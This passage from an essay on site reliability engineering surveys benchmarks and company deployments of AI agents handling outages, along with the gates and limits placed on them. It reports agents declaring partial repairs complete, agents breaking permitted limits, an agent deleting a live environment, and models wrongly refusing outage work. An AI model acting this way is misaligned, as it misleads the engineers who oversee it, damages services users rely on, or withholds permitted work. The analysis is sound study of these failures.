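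| Starting point | Nine of 20 minutes, one of 600 | 780 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Nothing improves, but no long outage happens | Ten of 20 minutes | 200 minutes | 20 minutes |
| A tool halves every outage, including one that would have lasted 1,400 minutes | Nine of 10 minutes, one of 700 | 790 minutes | 79 minutes |
| Automation prevents all the short outages | One of 600 minutes | 600 minutes | 600 minutes |

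In the second row, luck makes the team appear to have improved by 74 percent. In the third, its tool works perfectly, but the average gets slightly worse. In the last row, which is the most relevant to automation, programs take over the easy repairs. Only the hard ones remain in the record, so the average rises nearly eightfold even though users lose less time than before.

Recording more outages makes an improvement easier to detect, but only slowly. For example, if one outage in ten lasts 600 minutes and the rest last 20, a team that shortens every outage by 10 percent needs data from about 14,000 outages, half before the change and half after. That gives it an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

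In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report for Google, Davidovič found the same problem by simulation and called such averages "poorly suited" to decisions and trends. The simulations used incident data from three companies and included an improvement that always worked. Mean time to repair still got worse in 38 percent of runs for the first company, 40 percent for the second and 20 percent for the third, according to Blameless' *What are MTTx metrics good for*. The third company had the most incidents, 2,186 compared with 798 and 350 for the other two, in figures that Nash (2022) reproduces.

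The length of an incident is also a poor guide to its severity. Verica, the company that started the VOID, found no correlation between the two.

Counting failed requests against an error budget at least measures what users lost. But the total also depends heavily on rare long outages, as the table shows, so it can't quickly prove that a tool works either. A fairer test is to inject the same faults many times with and without the tool, as in a chaos experiment, and compare the results, though this only covers faults that engineers can think of.

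### What changes when the program isn't fixed

All of these programs followed rules that people had fixed in advance, but some of their problems had little to do with fixed rules and can also occur with AI agents. An agent that checks a plan once and applies it ten minutes later can overwrite newer work, just as the delayed Enactor did. A limit of 1 percent an hour restrains an agent as well as it does a script. People also lose practice whatever kind of software does the work. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to people who check the output of language models and may lose the expertise they need to catch errors.

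The benefits of conventional automation depend largely on fixed rules. Google considers consistency the main value of automating well-defined procedures. A script handles the same input the same way every time, and once engineers fix a bug in it, the bug is gone wherever the script runs. An agent may handle two identical requests differently, and correcting its instructions makes a mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. Engineers who replace a dependable failover script with an agent would lose predictability, and they would gain little if the routine can be specified completely.

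Fixed rules also make conventional automation fail in situations its designers didn't foresee. Google's *AI in SRE* argues that modern services have become too complex for "traditional, deterministic automation" to handle fully. An agent might have questioned the empty list of machines, or proposed a way to recover from the lease collapse, for which no procedure existed. It might also have restarted the wrong machines. Nash's 75 percent comes largely from programs that couldn't adapt to unforeseen situations, so it is a poor forecast of how often people will have to intervene when they use agents.

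## AI agents on call: benchmarks and deployments

An engineer has to take over when a fault falls outside a conventional program's rules. An AI agent can read the logs, form an explanation and try an unscripted repair, so several companies now send alerts to an agent first. Researchers have tested agents at this work by introducing faults into running copies of online services, and engineers at Google, Anthropic and Amazon have described what agents do in their own operations. These companies also sell AI models or tools, and they report the speed of agents more readily than the mistakes agents make.

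### One fault at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su et al., 2026) tests agents on 90 problems in running applications such as a hotel booking site and a social network. In a typical problem, software injects one fault, such as a wrong network port. The agent has 30 minutes to identify the cause and stop the failure. Another model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, and a program checks whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy. A human expert agreed with the grading model on 95 of 100 diagnoses.

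Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest success rate for diagnosis, at 72.6 percent. Stratus, an agent designed for operations, had the highest for repair, at 78.5 percent. Both agents ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.7 percent of its runs, more than any other agent.

Those figures come from systems in which nothing else was going wrong. Clark and colleagues then added brief, harmless disturbances, such as an unrelated program restarting. Claude Code's combined rate fell to 53.7 percent, and Stratus's fell from 54.8 to 39.6 percent. The agents tended to assume that the first plausible anomaly was the fault. In several runs they found evidence of the real cause but ignored it because it had nothing to do with the anomaly they were investigating.

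A correct diagnosis helped, but agents could often repair the failure without one. Depending on the agent, repairs succeeded in 68 to 89 percent of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22 to 62 percent after a wrong one. Sometimes an agent recognized a symptom and applied the usual remedy without knowing why it worked, as engineers on call often do. At other times it saw that the failure persisted and tried something else.

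If a change leaves the system worse off, Stratus reverses it before trying another, so failed repairs don't accumulate on top of the original fault. Clark and colleagues credit this undo-and-retry mechanism for Stratus's high repair rate. In undisturbed systems, Stratus averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

The rule works only if the agent can reverse the change and tell whether it did harm. Stratus can restore an old setting but not a deleted disk. Harm may be hard to judge when other things are going wrong. Stratus's repair rate fell from 78.5 percent without disturbances to 61.1 percent with them, while the other agents' rates hardly changed. Stratus may have mistaken passing disturbances for effects of its own repairs, though the study didn't test this.

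All the agents struggled with unfamiliar failures. On 13 problems of types that earlier benchmarks lacked, Claude Code's combined rate was 28.2 percent. In one problem, a disk returned occasional read errors, and neither Claude Code nor Stratus proposed checking it in any run. In others, a short overload caused a surge of retries that kept the service down after the overload had passed, much as the expired leases did at AWS in 2025. No agent identified both conditions that together caused the collapse. Thirteen problems give only a rough estimate, and Claude Code did better on them with disturbances than without.

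### Sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) tries to come closer to real operations, where engineers on call are not told that exactly one incident is under way. Each run injects about 60 faults over an hour, at a pace that rises fourfold, and then continues for half an hour without new ones. The software removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes. On average, about six faults are active at once, with a peak of 10 or 11.

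The mix of faults follows the causes Ghosh and colleagues found at Microsoft Teams. Some faults are plausible code changes that pass the service's own tests, such as a new price check that rejects prices under a dollar. Every two minutes the software starts the agent, which has 110 seconds to read all the alerts so far, consult its notes and act.

The score follows each fault through three stages. For a given fault, a is 1 if the agent groups at least one of its alerts into a matching incident, b is 1 if the agent names exactly the right service and the faulty part, and c is 1 if it repairs the fault before the software removes it. Each is otherwise 0. If the agent attempts a forbidden action at any time, such as reading a protected secret, d is 1 for the whole run. The score is

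100 × (1 − d/2) × average over faults of (a + ab + abc)/3

Because of the products in the formula, an agent earns nothing for a later stage unless it has passed the earlier ones. In an example from the study, a run has four faults. The agent completes all three stages for the first, only recognizes the second, and misses the other two. Its score is 100 × (1 + 1/3)/4, or 33.3, and a single forbidden attempt would halve it to 16.7. An agent that recognized all four faults but went no further would also score 33.3.

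Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, nine of them on two different models. These are some of the results:

| Method | Model | Recognized | Located | Repaired | Harm to users | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 85% | 31.3 |
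| ORBIT | Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93% | 25.6 |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 87% | 25.4 |
| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 151% | 23.5 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 86% | 20.4 |

"Harm to users" is the number of failed and slow requests as a percentage of the number in a run where nobody responds, so a figure above 100 percent means the response made things worse for users.

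The winner, Keep-agent, uses fixed rules to group alerts and calls the model once per turn to diagnose faults and plan repairs. Runbook, which came second, is a program without any AI that looks up each alert in a table and carries out the listed action, such as undoing a release when errors rise. It repaired only 2.4 percent of faults, though this was a larger share than any agent repaired, and its 179 actions left users slightly worse off than no response would have.

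Most agents could detect problems but couldn't fix them in time. Only Keep-agent took any faults through all three stages: one of 57 in one run and two of 59 in another. Agents often acted on the right service but applied the wrong remedy. Of ReAct's 46 actions, 44 targeted faults that nobody repaired. In one run, Claude Code identified the failing service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the safety rules rejected. It then made the correct repair by rolling back the release, but the software removed the fault two minutes later, before the rollback could take effect. As faults accumulated, ReAct wrote about nine times as many incident reports per turn but still rarely acted.

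The time limits explain some of this. If a fault lasts four minutes, the agent has about two turns to notice it, find the cause and repair it. Many alerts fire only after a problem has lasted a minute, and deploying corrected code can take several minutes. Engineers would probably miss many of these faults too, but Tian and colleagues didn't test any people. Real faults seldom disappear by themselves after twelve minutes.

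In shorter runs, ReAct had until the end of the run to repair each fault. It repaired 50 percent of faults when there were five and 18 percent when there were ten. Other conditions also differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fewer faults from the effect of more time.

Tian and colleagues also chose inexpensive models, far from the strongest available, and kept each run under $8. A diagnosis that named the right cause in unexpected words earned nothing. On one application, ReAct scored between 7.3 and 20.1 depending on which faults the schedule happened to include. The study is therefore a poor guide to what the best agents could do with more time. But all the methods faced the same faults, and only one agent on one of the two models beat a lookup table.

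### An hour for each incident, with stronger models

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) gave stronger models more time, allowing an hour for each of 20 incidents. The incidents took place in two open-source business applications and a workplace chat service modeled on Slack. Ten models made 3,000 attempts in all. To pass, an agent had to leave the service healthy for three minutes under continuing traffic. The repair also had to last, for example through a restart, and the agent could not damage protected data or touch anything outside the permitted scope.

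The best combination of model and reasoning setting passed 64.3 percent of the time. The average pass rate over all settings was 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 54 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, and between 26 and 44 percent for the other eight models.

The agents usually found the right repair quickly but often failed afterwards. They took the first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55 percent of the runs with usable records, they carried out every step of the reference repair, but only 59 percent of those runs passed. The other 672 failed in two main ways:

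- In 340 runs, the service hadn't recovered. Sometimes a queue was still draining, but more often the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that the agent didn't clean up.
- In 329 runs, the agent broke a safety rule, often by changing something again after it was already correct. One recurring example was raising a limit on database connections past its permitted maximum.

Agents that stopped after completing a repair passed 70 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those that made further changes. From the lowest reasoning setting to the highest, the pass rate rose by 4.6 points, which could be chance, while the cost of a run more than doubled.

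Agents were also poor at recognizing when a repair was unfinished. In incidents with several faults, they made only part of the repair in 595 runs, but reported the repair as complete in 549 of them. Only 15 of the 595 runs passed.

Thirteen of the 20 incidents involve the chat service, so the rates may not hold for other systems. A failed run doesn't always mean that users suffered, since an agent could restore the service and still fail for changing a forbidden setting. Fu and colleagues did not test people, but they cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases. In that test, human administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of problems, compared with 17.9 percent for the best automated system.

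Some models also refused to work on an outage because their safeguards misclassified the task as a cyberattack. Retrying usually worked, but a company that relies on an agent at night needs a backup responder in case the agent keeps refusing.

### Google's agent and its gate

Google lets agents repair its live services, but only through a separate system that can refuse. Its 2026 design has five levels of autonomy. At every level above the lowest, software monitors the service, and the levels differ in who does the rest:

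| Level | Investigates | Approves the repair | Carries it out | Handles new, multi-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1 | AI | Person | Person | Person |
| L2 | AI | Person | AI | Person |
| L3 | AI | AI | AI | Person |
| L4 | AI | AI | AI | AI |

Google's investigating agent is called AI Operator. It works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. An alert passes through these steps:

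1. Other agents, which can only read data, spend about two minutes collecting recent changes, anomalies and similar incidents, and attach them to the alert.
2. AI Operator tests several explanations in parallel, guided by examples of how engineers investigated earlier incidents, and chooses a repair.
3. It submits the repair to the gate, a system called Actus, which turns the request into an exact plan. AI Operator cannot run the commands itself.
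4. The gate does a dry run, which predicts what the plan would change without changing anything. It also checks that the repair belongs to an open incident and doesn't conflict with another action in progress.
5. If the risk is high or the system is in an unusual state, the gate lowers an L3 request to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it.
6. The gate carries out the plan and checks whether it worked.
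7. If the alert clears, AI Operator stops. If not, it investigates again. When it can't find the cause, or the incident falls outside its limits, it hands the case to an engineer with a full record of what it has done.

Engineers can also press a "red button" that pauses every agent action in progress, blocks new ones or withdraws L3 permission everywhere.

The gate uses fixed rules, so its limits don't change when Google replaces the model behind AI Operator. For example, before the gate moves traffic away from a location, it checks that the other locations have enough capacity. It applies the same rule whether an agent or a person makes the request. The gate closely resembles Google's older safety service for conventional scripts. Google's risk assessment also depends on the time of day, other incidents and the remaining error budget, so the same repair may need a person's approval on one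 day and not on another.

Google tests agents every night on recent incidents whose correct repair a person has confirmed, and an agent must do well on these tests to earn more autonomy. "Undo the release" earns no credit unless the agent names the exact program and version. The confirmed repairs come from on-call engineers. When they close an incident, software suggests what they did to end it, and they accept, change or reject the suggestion. This saves work, but a tired engineer might accept a suggestion that is only nearly right, and agents would then get credit for making the same mistake.

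AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents. Google publishes neither the share it resolved nor the share it made worse. The two results that Google does publish concern tools that help engineers at L1:

- Google gave engineers a suggested cause and next steps in some incidents and not in others. The suggestions shortened the mean time to mitigation, meaning the time until users stop suffering, by 10 percent.
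- Investigation dashboards, which gather the relevant evidence for an incident on one screen, shortened it by about 44 percent "for supported incidents".

The 10 percent figure is better evidence because it comes from an A/B test, whereas Google doesn't explain what it compared to get the 44 percent. The dashboards draw on more than a hundred automated checks that product teams built for their own services, so the incidents they support may be the more familiar ones. Both figures are averages, which a few long outages can distort. Google has more incidents to average than most companies, but it doesn't say how many it averaged or give a margin of error.

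### Mostly reading

In his March 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie describes using Anthropic's models to keep the company's service running. He said Claude could not take over from engineers on call, and pointed out that his team was still hiring. But he had begun to consult Claude before his monitoring dashboards, because it searches logs much faster than a person can.

On New Year's Eve, Claude investigated a rise in server errors for Palcuie. It traced the errors to requests that each contained exactly 22 images, then found that about 200 accounts were sending them. Those accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 created at about the same time, most of which had not yet sent anything. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would otherwise have filed an ordinary bug report and not alerted the team that handles account abuse.

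Claude was much worse at telling causes from coincidences. Anthropic's servers store intermediate results for text a model has already processed. If they lose these results, they have to process the text again, and on Palcuie's graphs requests double just as errors appear. Each time, Claude concluded that traffic had grown and that Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He says written instructions can cover this case, but not the other 99 in which Claude might make the same kind of mistake. Newer models may do better, though the agents in *SREGym* also tended to settle on the first anomaly that looked like a cause.

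Amazon's Kiro team uses an agent to investigate alerts about the service behind its coding tools. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9 percent of the agent's tool calls only read data. Its access to Amazon's cloud accounts is read-only, a sensible restriction after the December 2025 outage, in which Amazon's Kiro agent deleted a live environment. In one case, an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the agent posted a diagnosis with its evidence less than 14 minutes later. It had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a capacity problem, and it left the on-call engineer to decide what to do next.

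A large share of reads shows that investigation is mostly reading. A single harmful write can still make the agent unsafe, and its diagnoses can still be wrong. Somarouthu gives no overall accuracy figure. To guard against error, the team has the agent query models from three different companies in ambiguous cases and gather more evidence if their answers differ. When ten agents detect the same incident, a shared record ensures that only one reports it to the team responsible.

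Another Anthropic team has made Claude the first responder when the system that tests and merges the company's code fails. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, which also advertises the product, reports that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. An engineer then usually reviews a fix that Claude has written. It doesn't report how often the first analysis is right, but does acknowledge that Claude sometimes needs correcting.

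This team also uses a separate agent to release new features gradually, and that agent has the permissions of the engineer who built it. Google forbids this and gives each agent its own identity, with access granted only when a task needs it, so that an agent following one bad instruction can't do everything a senior engineer is allowed to do.

### Who should get the first alert

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that companies should go much further. In his view, teams set their alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers. If an agent answers the alerts instead, a company can investigate thousands of weak signals, such as a gradual 3 percent rise in response time. He thinks the agent should dismiss false alarms, propose code changes for the problems it can fix, and page a person only for something "genuinely novel". Tane is building a company based on this idea.

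Having an agent investigate an alert costs less than having an engineer do it, but the expense can still be large. In Fu and colleagues' tests, runs with GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $3.28 each. At that price, a thousand investigations a day would cost about $100,000 a month. Dismissing a false alarm should cost less than a full repair, but a company would still have to limit how many alerts its agents investigate.

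Tane suggests a small trial in which a team gives an agent read-only access, lets it investigate the team's noisiest alert for two weeks, and counts how often the engineers find something it missed. This would show whether the agent can dismiss false alarms, since a noisy alert produces mostly those, but it would reveal much less about serious incidents. If the alert fired 50 times and the agent missed nothing, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate would still be about 6 percent, by the rule of three.

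Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects agents to handle many incidents successfully but worries about the exceptions. He describes an agent on call as a control system, like the automation in an aircraft. According to Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics, a control system must be more complex to handle more kinds of situations. Agents are complex enough to deal with a wide range of failures, but the same complexity makes them hard for people to predict. Hochstein doesn't expect better models to fix this, because a more capable agent may behave less like a human colleague.

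In the incident he fears, a failure is too hard for the agents, but they don't recognize this, so they don't call for help. They try a repair that makes things worse, then try others. By the time an engineer arrives, the original fault is mixed up with the effects of the agents' repairs, and the engineer may have to work against agents that are still making changes. Engineers were in a similar position with conventional automation during the AWS outage of October 2025, when they had to switch off automatic failover.

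Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent can tell that it has failed. The benchmark results support Hochstein's view. Agents in *Incident-Arena* declared 92 percent of their partial repairs complete, and an agent that thinks it has fixed the problem has no reason to page anyone. In *SRE-Marathon*, several methods left users worse off than no response would have.

Companies can reduce this risk without giving up agents as first responders. The monitoring system can check whether a repair worked, as Google's gate does, so that the decision to call a person doesn't depend on the agent's assessment. Companies can page an engineer after the first failed repair, when there is only one change to understand. They can also limit how often an agent may act. Google requires such a limit, along with a way to interrupt the agent. These measures would bring people into incidents earlier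 than Tane wants, but engineers could still sleep through false alarms and simple repairs.

### More changes, more outages

Agents also write much of the code that engineers, or other agents, must then keep running. Google is preparing for companies to make four times as many code changes as before. Anthropic says its engineers already ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

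The effect on reliability could be large even if AI-written code is as good as human code. By the figure in Google's error budget policy, changes cause about 70 percent of outages. If the number of changes quadruples and each is as risky as before, the number of outages becomes

0.3 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 times the old number

To stay within the same error budget, the company would have to reduce the chance that each change causes an outage by about three quarters. If AI-written changes were also riskier, it would need a larger reduction.

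It is uncertain how much riskier AI-written changes are. Clark and colleagues cite a report that AI-generated code has 1.7 times as many defects as human code. If outages rose in proportion to defects, they would reach five times the old number, but many defects never cause an outage. The paper also cites a survey to claim that 43 percent of AI-written changes "escape testing and cause production issues". The headline of the cited news article says only that these changes need debugging in production, which could mean an outage or an odd line in a log. Companies that sell testing or monitoring tools often commission such surveys, and a figure for AI-written code is hard to interpret without the same figure for human-written code.

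Individual cases show that the problem is real but not how common it is. Clark and colleagues also cite a March 2026 Business Insider report that Amazon tightened its controls on code after several outages, including one caused by AI.

Faster change also makes it riskier to roll back a release, which is the most dependable repair. Rolling back the latest release usually removes one faulty change, but if the company has merged dozens of changes since the last good version, returning to it may also remove bug fixes and security patches. Google calls this the Intervening Pull Request Problem. It recommends putting new code behind switches that engineers can turn off one at a time, and having AI write a targeted fix that leaves the other changes in place. The switches are safer during an outage because engineers can test them beforehand. A hurried fix adds another AI-written change, and in *SRE-Marathon*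 agents rarely repaired anything while the fault was active.

Companies also differ on how people should check so much code. Google thinks reviewing every line no longer works, because tired reviewers approve changes without reading them properly. It wants engineers to review designs and safety limits before an agent writes the code, and requires a different agent to write the tests. Anthropic still requires approval for every change and names a person responsible for it. Neither company has published results showing which approach lets fewer faults through.

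### What became of the older practices

These companies have kept much of site reliability engineering but changed who does the work:

| Practice | In these deployments |
|---|---|
| Service level objectives | Kept, and extended to the agents |
| Incident records and handovers | Kept, with agents writing them |
| Gradual releases | Kept, with an agent setting the pace at Anthropic |
| Postmortems | Altered: agents write drafts that people correct |
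| Paging an engineer first | Altered: agents investigate first, and on one team decide whether to wake anyone |
| Written procedures | Greatly expanded |
| Practicing repairs by hand | Dropped as a goal at Google |

Some engineers want to set targets for agents as they would for any other service. Slides on the USENIX website from an October 2025 talk propose that an agent offer its first explanation within 30 seconds, that engineers find at least 70 percent of its contributions helpful, and that the agent have its own error budget. The slides present these as needs, not results.

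Google also uses AI to find failures that its usual indicators miss. Its Detectr system groups complaints from social media, forums and customer support, and reports likely outages. Detectr could help on days like the one when Google received 40 support tickets for a service whose error budget was untouched. Google says earlier detection has spared customers hundreds of hours of disruption in total.

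Agents spare people the most tedious work in postmortems and handovers. Palcuie gives Claude the chat log, the meeting transcript and a template, and gets a readable draft that is about 80 percent right. But Claude tends to name a single root cause, and it lacks information about a system's history, such as why nobody ever tested the backup database. Palcuie therefore tells Claude to mark every uncertain point, and the team doesn't treat the document as official until a person has resolved each one. Claude uses old postmortems as evidence in later work, so errors left in them would spread.

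Kiro's team has had similar trouble. According to Somarouthu, the program that collects lessons for future sessions once accepted whatever text was waiting. Engineers and a nightly job now maintain the agent's procedures. At Anthropic, the agent that handles failed code tests adds to its list of lessons automatically.

The use of written procedures is growing, contrary to the preference in Google's first book, which considered them better suited to systems that change slowly. Kiro's agent has 107 written procedures and opens the one that fits the alert. One procedure at Anthropic is 617 lines long. Agents make such extensive procedures practical because they can read a long document in seconds and help update it after each incident. Google now has agents that revise its procedures based on how engineers use them in real incidents.

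The most disputed change is that engineers get less practice repairing systems by hand. Palcuie worries that experienced engineers will lose their skills and that new ones will never acquire them, because agents will handle the easy incidents on which people used to learn. Engineers who are no longer woken by incidents may also put less effort into fixing the causes. Google calls it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the scale of its systems, and wants its engineers to design the limits and tests for agents instead.

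Google's design still hands the hardest incidents to people, the arrangement Bainbridge warned about in 1983. Google also requires an automated or manual backup for every agent, and plans for keeping the business running if the AI fails. Engineers can carry out a manual backup only if they still know how to run the service, and Google doesn't describe any exercise in which they must run it with the agents switched off.
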